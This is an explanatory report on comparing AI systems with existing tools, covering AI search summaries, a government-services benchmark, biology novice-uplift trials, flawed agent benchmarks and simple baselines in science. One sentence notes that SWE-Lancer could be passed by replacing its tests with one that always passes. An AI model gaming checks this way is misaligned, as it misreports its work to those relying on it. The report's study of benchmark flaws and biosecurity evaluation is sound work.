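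Evidence on ChatGPT use suggests that search habits can change slowly. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported on a study of households' web browsing in which wider access to ChatGPT's search feature reduced traditional searches by 9.4% on average and by 17.0% after twenty weeks. But a later version of the study, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), found no detectable overall change in traditional searches after access widened among households that already used ChatGPT without an account, although searches fell in households that had searched less to begin with.

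Another slow effect could make both tools worse. AI summaries depend on pages that other people write, and many of those people earn money from visits. If the summaries reduce visits and these people publish less, ordinary search and AI summaries will both have less to draw on, and a two-week survey can't detect this.

Individual websites have had little success in protecting themselves. Since 31 August 2026, any site has been able to leave Google's summaries without losing its place in the ordinary results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* followed 423 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. By November, only one of them, Reuters, had disappeared from the summaries, and it hasn't said whether it opted out. According to the paper, a site gains little by leaving on its own, because Google can write the summary from other sources.

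### Google's response

Google disputes that its summaries harm websites. According to MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google’s metamorphosis*, Google called earlier studies that linked the summaries to fewer clicks flawed, and said that search still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day". The figure may well be right, but it could have been much higher without the summaries.

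A reasonable objection to the earlier studies, which compared searches that had summaries with searches that didn't, is that Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions, which people would click on less anyway. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar searches with and without the summary. The simpler comparison would have given almost the same answer here. In the group that used Google as normal, people clicked 0.38 times per search with a summary and 0.63 times without one, so they clicked about 40% less often when there was a summary.

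Google also says the clicks websites still get are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen checked this in their revised paper by measuring how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left immediately. They found no difference between the groups. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't record. Google might also mean only the clicks on links inside the summaries. These made up about 8% of clicks in the experiment, too few to study closely.

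Google could help settle the matter by publishing results from experiments on its own users. It now shows website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, as Southern (2026) reported in December in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. But these figures can't show how many clicks a site would have had if Google had shown only links.

### Accuracy on questions about government services

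For some questions, a correct answer matters much more than a quick one. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of New York City's official chatbot, which told small businesses that they could fire employees who reported harassment, and told restaurants that they could serve cheese that rats had bitten.

To test how well AI systems answer such questions, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,097 questions from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, on subjects such as fees, deadlines and who can get a benefit, and two researchers checked them. Each question has eight options, and one or more are correct. An answer is marked right only if it includes every correct option and no wrong ones, so guessing almost never works.

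Ten language models with access to web search answered the questions. Five people also answered 150 of the questions, using any search engine and with no time limit.

| | Accuracy on the 150 questions | Accuracy on all 4,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people with a search engine (average) | 92.67% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 77.33% | 78.28% |

On the shared questions, the people got an average of 139 right and Gemini got 116. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The people's scores had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 89% to 97% for their average. Gemini's 95% interval is about 71% to 84%.

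But five people can't represent the public. Anyone willing to answer 150 questions about government services is probably more patient than most, and Liu and colleagues call this an "attentive" human baseline. Someone checking a parking rule on their phone would probably do worse.

The conditions also favoured the people. They had unlimited time, whereas each model could make at most three rounds of searches and retrieve ten pages. The models also had to use the Exa search service, so its results may have caused some of their errors. The people could use any search engine, so they may have read AI summaries too. The comparison is therefore between careful people using today's search engines and models working alone under a limit, not between search with and without AI.

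Even so, the errors suggest that the models were bad at finding information, which a search engine does well. Liu and colleagues attribute 72.1% of the failures to this problem rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge. Accuracy averaged 65.6% on questions about national government and 56.7% on local ones. A model may never open the city website that a resident with a local question could go to directly.

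Some models often didn't search, and those that searched more didn't always answer more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of the questions and answered 62.4% correctly, while DeepSeek V3.2 searched for 99.8% and answered 51.1% correctly. None of the ten models was among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, especially with a larger search allowance.

Whether the extra accuracy of searching is worth a person's time depends on the question. Suppose searching takes someone five minutes longer than asking a model, and their time is worth $20 an hour. Searching for the answers to 100 questions would cost about $167 in time and produce about 15 more correct answers, or about $11 for each extra correct answer. That would be well worth it for a tax deadline or a benefit claim, but probably not for a library's opening hours.

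## Chatbots against the internet alone for novices in a biology laboratory

Some comparisons between chatbots and the internet measure danger instead of usefulness. AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge is already online, so a chatbot that only repeats it would add little risk. Researchers therefore compare people who have a chatbot and the internet with people who have only the internet. Equal results are reassuring here, although they counted against the chatbots in the medical trial with members of the public.

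*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes this approach as asking whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, instead of whether it ever produces dangerous text. Suppose N people attempt something harmful, and each succeeds with probability p₀ using the internet and p₁ using a chatbot as well. The chatbot then adds this many successes on average:

N × (p₁ − p₀)

The added risk depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so a large ratio can be misleading. Over 1,000 attempts, a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% is a fivefold increase but adds only 0.4 successes on average, while a rise from 10% to 15% adds 50. A chatbot might also increase the number of attempts by persuading more people that they could succeed, but a trial that recruits and pays its participants can't measure that effect.

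An inconclusive result is also more dangerous here than in a clinic, which can keep its script and lose little if it can't tell whether an agent is better. An AI company that treats an inconclusive trial as proof of safety may release a dangerous model, so it matters a lot how large an effect the trial could have missed.

### Five standard tasks in eight weeks

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and worked alone on five standard tasks, with goals but no instructions. Three core tasks together represented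 the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus.

The control group could use search engines, videos and websites, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The other group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally catch dangerous biology questions turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

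The single-task figures below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
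| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (P = 0.759).

### What nine completions can show

So few people finished that one or two could have reversed the result. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the models would have seemed to help. The ratio of the two observed rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting novices' chances of finishing by about three quarters to models multiplying them by about two and a half.

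Hong and colleagues expected much higher success rates when they planned the trial, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% completion rate they observed in the control group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

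The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because the same people went through them in order and anyone who got further early on counted again at each later step.

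The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). This is probably a better estimate than the raw ratio of 0.79 because it uses much more of the data. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

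### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Completing all core tasks | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
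| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters expected 27% of novices with models to finish, which would have been about 21 people, but only four did. They may have been less wrong about how much models help relative to the internet. The ratio of their two median forecasts was 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The virologists overestimated both success rates the most, but the ratio of their forecasts was 1.33, almost the same as the pooled estimate. Much of their error came from expecting the laboratory work to be easier for beginners than it was.

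Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. That fivefold increase in novices' success would only roughly double the initial estimate, which also covers accidents and people who aren't novices.

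### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a very different result. In the study, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight benchmarks. Overall accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and about 17% with models. The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high.

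On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models can't explain the difference between the two studies.

On the eighth benchmark, novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to find it. If so, much of the models' advantage elsewhere may have come from helping novices find information. But this benchmark had other problems, including missing instructions and models that refused to answer.

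Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. As in the medical trial, the models often did better alone than with a user. On one molecular biology test, they scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar result for another written task. The odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to models. But success with a model is uplift only if similar people fail without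 one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the control group learned to grow cells using the internet, much more than the researchers had expected.

Written tests don't always show uplift either. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had experts grade attack plans written by non-experts. In July 2026 they reported confirmed uplift over public tools for radiological weapons but not for biological ones, though this doesn't rule out biological uplift.

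### Why written and hands-on results can differ

A novice can copy a model's answer into a written test, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out the advice, notice when it isn't working and find out why. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

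Expert-written test questions also contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts, much as medical exam questions do. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that participants in such studies often use AI less than researchers expect. Most of its interviewees thought that if a study is meant to find the most a model can contribute, participants should be trained in AI tools or already know them. In Hong and colleagues' study, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, even after training. People who used models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, but heavier use may still have helped, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

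A lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because among the individual tasks, models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on practical skill. They didn't improve the success rate at assembling DNA, although part of that task is done entirely on a computer.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what went wrong. Sixty people with models had made the necessary choices on the computer, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a fully correct combination in their last attempt, and that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of the 21%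 (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know whether the people who chose wrongly would also have failed at the manual part. If they were less able on average than those who chose correctly, 41% is too high for the whole group. The finding still matters because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for poor manual skill. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they give better answers to poorly written questions.

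Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse, because basic skills may be enough. The high success rate at growing cells without any AI supports this. But only 6.6% completed all three core tasks, which suggests that combining several basic skills is still hard for most beginners, at least within eight weeks.

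### Experts, newer models and a changing internet

Novices may be the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree can ask more precise questions and spot bad advice, so models may make trained people more dangerous well before they help beginners. A trial of novices would then reveal the danger late. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a small increase in their chances of success could matter. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR that studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard task.

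The models tested are also out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the frontier models of late 2026 are much stronger. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they were made before there was evidence that many failures came from errors that newer models avoid. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap.

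Both Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept AI summaries out of their control groups' searches, so they compared models with an internet that most people no longer use. Blocking AI also isn't fully reliable, since four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted using it occasionally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers stop calling such trials "human uplift studies" and instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative to which the AI is compared.

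An internet without AI is the better baseline for estimating how much risk AI has added in total. To estimate how much risk one new model would add, researchers should compare it with today's internet, including the AI that people can already use.

But using today's internet as the only control could hide a gradual increase in novices' completion rate. Suppose five successive models each raise that rate by two percentage points, taking it from 6.6% to 16.6%. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would probably miss an increase that small, so if each trial's control group had the previous model, all five trials could find no significant uplift. Repeating the comparison with AI blocked for the control group would give researchers a much better chance of detecting the full ten-point increase.

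## Benchmarks and papers in which the simple competitor was weak or missing

The trials with novices had a control group, so readers could see how much people achieved without a model. Many AI benchmarks, however, list scores for agents but not for a much simpler method. Several well-known results became less impressive once other researchers added one. Papers about new methods often include a simple competitor that is outdated or badly set up.

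### Passing a test by doing nothing

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, has tasks for an airline and a shop. An agent could pass many of the impossible ones by doing nothing, because the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. For some tasks, it also checked whether the agent's replies contained a particular piece of text.

In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The task doesn't require any particular text in the reply, so an agent that ends the conversation without replying also passes.

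Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that answered every request with the entire database passed 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks only checked for text that the database contained.

The agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points below the score for doing nothing. It must have failed some of the impossible requests, because passing all of them would have given it at least 38%. It may still have helped many customers whose requests were possible.

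The larger problem is that a single score doesn't show how an agent performs on each of these two kinds of request. Suppose one agent completes half of the possible requests but wrongly grants half of the impossible ones. Another completes only a fifth of the possible requests but never grants an impossible one. Both score about 50%, although the difference would matter a lot to an airline.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks against their list of good practices. Six reported a non-AI baseline, which was human performance in every case. Only GAIA reported anything like a trivial agent, and that was a search engine, which is better described as an existing tool than as a method with no skill. Doing nothing scored 4.4% on WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by replacing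 the tests with one that always passes.

Benchmark flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, used selectors to check results on live websites. When the websites changed, the selectors failed, as they do in an ordinary script. This broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

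Some of these problems are easy to fix. CVE-Bench, a benchmark for hacking agents, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran the command. Another type succeeded automatically because of a networking mistake. Zhu and colleagues corrected both, which removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Readers can roughly correct an older τ-bench airline score by comparing it with 38% instead of zero.

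### Web tasks that a search engine could solve

The WebVoyager benchmark contains 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of around 90%, including 87% for OpenAI's web agent, Operator. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested a much simpler agent on 100 of the tasks. It wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the page contained the answer. It couldn't fill in forms or click anything on the website, but it solved 51 of the 100 tasks.

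About half of WebVoyager therefore hardly tested whether an agent could use a website. Operator must still have solved many of the harder tasks. If it solved everything the search agent could, it also solved about 73% of the rest. This estimate is rough, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The researchers then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. The search agent solved 22% of a sample of these, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. Operator solved 61%, even though the researchers had told it not to use Google. Its 39-point lead was about the same as its 36-point lead on WebVoyager. The search agent's results show that Operator's 87% on WebVoyager was a misleading measure of how well it could use websites, but they don't show that a search engine could replace it.

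Results on the new benchmark also cast doubt on how much web agents had improved. Of the six agents tested, only Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. People judged every result, whereas earlier studies often used a language model, whose judgments frequently differed from people's. All six agents are now well out of date, so their ranking matters less than the fact that high scores on WebVoyager had hidden it.

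*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) repairs the original benchmark. Its 535 tasks name the website the agent must use, so an agent can no longer pass by finding the answer elsewhere. It replaces dates that had passed with dates calculated on the day of the test, and removes questions that a model could probably answer from memory, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres.

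Operator succeeded 68.6% of the time on the repaired tasks, with results ranging from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. Both the tasks and the rules for passing them had changed, so the drop from 87% doesn't show that OpenAI miscounted. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.

### Asking the same model again

A missing competitor can also be a simpler way of using the same language model. Around 2023 and 2024, researchers built elaborate coding agents that criticised their own work, debugged it step by step or explored several solutions in parallel. A much simpler approach is to run the model again, since it can give a different answer each time.

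If a model solves a problem 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three is correct is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. The user also needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easier for code than for most other work because a program can test it.

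In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared simple strategies with leading coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They ran each system five times and recorded both accuracy and cost. The simple strategies were at least as accurate as the complex agents and cost much less. The agents' developers had shown that their systems beat a single attempt by a model, but a fair comparison would have given the model the same budget.

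HumanEval is far too easy for the models of 2026, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but it helped change how researchers report results. The same group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which shows each agent's cost next to its accuracy.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found a similar problem in newer research. In code evolution, a language model rewrites a program many times, and the system keeps the best-scoring versions as starting points for further changes. The paper tested two simple baselines on improving mathematical bounds, designing agents and entering machine-learning competitions, and they matched or beat more sophisticated systems in all three domains.

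In mathematics, how experts set up the problem and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the search method. In agent design, the test sets were small and scores varied a lot between runs, so the search often chose designs that had scored well by chance. The best designs were written by hand and simply took a majority vote among several answers. These results suggest that much of code evolution's success comes from the language model and the experts who prepare the problem, though they don't show that code evolution finds nothing useful.

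### Beating a slow method for fluid equations

Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. A standard numerical method usually divides space into a grid and calculates the changes step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have tried to save time by training neural networks, on the results of such simulations, to predict the answer directly.

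McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers on fluid-related equations that compared these networks with the existing tool on speed or something close to it. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and two were unclear. The papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

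The first of two proposed rules for a fair comparison is to compare a neural network and a numerical method at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often run the numerical method on a fine grid to produce training data, then report how much faster their less accurate network is than that run. But the numerical method could also be hundreds of times faster on a coarser grid.

The second rule is to use an efficient numerical method for the equation. A good method can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and even specialists may struggle to predict which will be fastest. McGreivy and Hakim attribute many violations of this rule to machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods.

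They repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. The table shows five of them.

| Problem | Network's speed in the original comparison | Network's speed against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, first paper | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, second paper | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
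| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a fluid | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first row, the original numerical method used a 64 by 64 grid. The stronger baseline used a different method on a 7 by 7 grid, which was accurate enough for a fair comparison. The network kept some advantage in this case and two others, and the numerical method won the remaining seven. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the ten cases may not represent the whole field.

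Even a network that is faster at equal accuracy may not save time overall, because someone first has to produce the training data and train the network. As with building a script, this work is worthwhile only if people use the network often enough.

The review also contains evidence that researchers leave out comparisons they would lose. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method known to be much slower than standard ones at this kind of problem. Only seven compared its speed or computational cost with a standard method anywhere in the text, and only five did so in the abstract. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 mentioned it in the abstract.

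This contrast is somewhat unfair, because the review included the 76 papers only if they made such a comparison. Some researchers may also have been interested in physics-informed networks for reasons other than speed. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Of the 232 abstracts in a broader random sample that described results as successes or failures, 220 mentioned only successes, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only failures. Three papers in the main review used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix.

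McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that this is evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Their search ended in April 2023, so it doesn't show whether newer papers are better. The review of 18 trading studies found weak reporting outside physics too.

### A dispute about predicting gene experiments

In the fluid papers, researchers mostly agree on what a good answer is, but in biology a dispute about simple baselines has turned into one about how to score predictions.

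Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how active thousands of other genes become. These experiments, called perturbations, can help identify targets for new drugs. Testing every gene, let alone every pair, would be expensive, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the results. Some are foundation models, which learn from measurements of millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task.

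*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The first task was to predict the effect of switching on two genes together. The models could learn from experiments on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and were tested on another 62 pairs.

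The main baseline simply adds the effects of the two genes:

activity with both = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 5.0 in an untreated cell, 6.0 when gene A is switched on and 5.5 when gene B is switched on, all on a logarithmic scale. The baseline predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5 when both are on. It needs no training and uses no data on pairs of genes, but every model had a substantially larger average error than the baseline.

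By definition, the additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain, so a more complex model should be most useful there. The researchers compared the models' predicted interactions with those of a baseline that predicted no change from an untreated cell. None of the models did better than this baseline either.

The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene whose perturbation was not in the training data. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training experiments for every gene, and another was a simple linear model. None of the deep-learning models that could do the task consistently beat either baseline. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, had separately reported a simple baseline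 that beat the leading deep-learning models.

Some of these models looked successful in earlier papers partly because their competitors were weak. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in the paper on scGPT, one of the foundation models, seems to have been set up to always predict no change for an unseen gene. Another competitor, CPA, wasn't designed for unseen genes.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to avoid the opposite mistake. They asked the models' developers to check their code, and they kept the original version of CPA when its developers sent a correction that made its results worse. But the study covered only four datasets, all from laboratory-grown cell lines, mostly cancer cells. A linear model that had learned from perturbation experiments in a different cell line did better than every other method, so the right training data may matter more than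 the size of the model.

### Did the scoring favour the simple methods?

The average baseline predicts the same result for every gene, so it can't help someone choose which gene to target. If it gets one of the best scores, the scoring method may be flawed.

*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) explains how a simple average can outscore deep-learning models at predicting how cells respond to perturbations. A common score measures how well the predicted changes from untreated cells correlate with the real ones. But many perturbations have similar effects, such as causing stress or stopping cells from dividing. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in a particular phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells. A method that predicts only these shared effects gets a high correlation even if it captures nothing specific to individual genes. On all ten datasets,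 the average baseline scored higher than the three deep-learning models tested.

One solution to misleading scores is to measure how well a model predicts the ways in which one perturbation differs from the others. On this stricter test, some models partly recovered the effects of groups of related genes, but predicting unseen perturbations was harder than the usual scores suggest.

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues argue that a useful score should clearly separate predictions known to be good from those known to be uninformative, and that several common scores don't. *Diversity by Design* (2025) had already warned that some scores reward predicting the average. Across 14 datasets and 13 scores, Miller and colleagues found that scores that used rankings or gave more weight to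 certain genes worked better. On these scores, deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes even the additive one.

In the workshop talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, two of the original critics, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), set out the strengths and weaknesses of each score. They accept that shared effects make the average baseline look better on the usual correlation. But they point out that if a score covers only the genes that changed most, a model could wrongly predict changes in hundreds of unaffected genes without losing any points. Scientists who used such a model to choose experiments would waste time following up the false alarms.

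In the largest comparison of 2026, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. The results support parts of both positions. When they compared predicted and actual gene activity directly, most correlations were above 0.95, because most genes hardly change and even a poor model can predict that. When they scored how well each method identified the affected genes, a deep-learning model called PerturbNet was clearly the best. The genes it identified overlapped with the genes actually affected by 56% on average, while most other methods did poorly on several datasets.

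For pairs of genes, however, the additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models when one or both genes had already been tested alone. No method worked consistently for predicting responses in a new type of cell.

Other work from 2026 shows that the dispute isn't over. A review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats scoring as unsettled. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported success for a simple method on four datasets, though on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. In October, *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* still described limited agreement about which kinds of model work best.

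In November, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reported that the average of the training experiments had a correlation of 0.267 with the real changes, compared with 0.076 and 0.103 for two versions of GEARS, an older deep-learning model. This kind of score can favour an average, so the result doesn't refute Miller and colleagues. The comparison also didn't include PerturbNet.

The best choice for a laboratory therefore depends on what it wants to predict. If it has tested two genes separately and wants to predict their combined effect, it should start with the additive baseline, which requires almost no computation. If it wants a list of the genes that an untested perturbation will affect, an average is of little use, and a model such as PerturbNet may be worth trying. The laboratory could test the model on experiments of its own that it has held back, counting how many of the affected genes the model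 finds and how many unaffected genes it wrongly includes.

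## Arguments for and against the existing tool as the yardstick

People who build, buy and regulate AI agents disagree even about whether the existing tool is the right comparison. Researchers who argue about how to score gene predictions do agree that the test should include a simple competitor. The table shows the main comparisons between an AI system and a tool or source people already used.

| Existing tool | AI system and its date | Kind of test | Better results | Lower cost |
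|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download script | Browser agent with a 2025 model | System alone | Script | Script, before building costs |
| Keyword search in a shop | Agent using the same search, 2025 model | System alone | Agent | Keyword search |
| Library of clinical calculators | Language model from 2024 | System alone | Calculators where they applied, the model over all questions | Not measured |
| DXplain, a diagnostic program | GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, tested in 2024 | System alone, with input prepared by doctors | No significant difference | Not measured |
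| Competition-winning planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | System alone | Roughly equal | Planner |
| TPE, a tuning algorithm, with about 300 trials | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | System alone | Roughly equal | TPE |
| TPE with five trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | System alone | Agent | Depends on the price of a trial |
| Index fund, January to November 2026 | Six trading agents, tested in 2026 | System alone | Fund | Fund |
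| Ordinary sources for medical decisions | Three chatbots from 2024 | People with each tool | Ordinary sources for naming conditions, no significant difference in choosing care | Not measured |
| Google without AI summaries | Google with them, early 2026 | People with each tool | Same ratings, accuracy not measured | Not measured |
| Internet without AI, for laboratory novices | Internet and models from 2025 | People with each tool | No significant difference | Not measured |

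The existing tool was cheaper in nearly every comparison that included cost. But the costs counted were mostly running costs, which leave out the hours a developer spends on a script. Results on quality were more mixed. AI did better mainly where it had to interpret a vague request, where it had little data to learn from, or where nobody had written a tool for part of the job.

### Reasons to compare with the existing tool

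A buyer chooses between options, so the difference between them matters more than how good either one is. Kapoor and colleagues take this view when they separate evaluations for buyers from evaluations for researchers, and the earlier formula for value per task shows why. Subtracting the tool's value from the agent's gives:

(p_agent − p_tool)·(b + h) − (c_agent − c_tool) − (s_agent − s_tool)/n

The agent's accuracy matters only relative to the tool's. If a correct report is worth $5 and an error costs $10, an agent that is right 90% of the time is worth $1.50 more per task than a tool that is right 80% of the time, but $0.75 less than one that is right 95% of the time. These figures exclude the costs of setup, maintenance and running.

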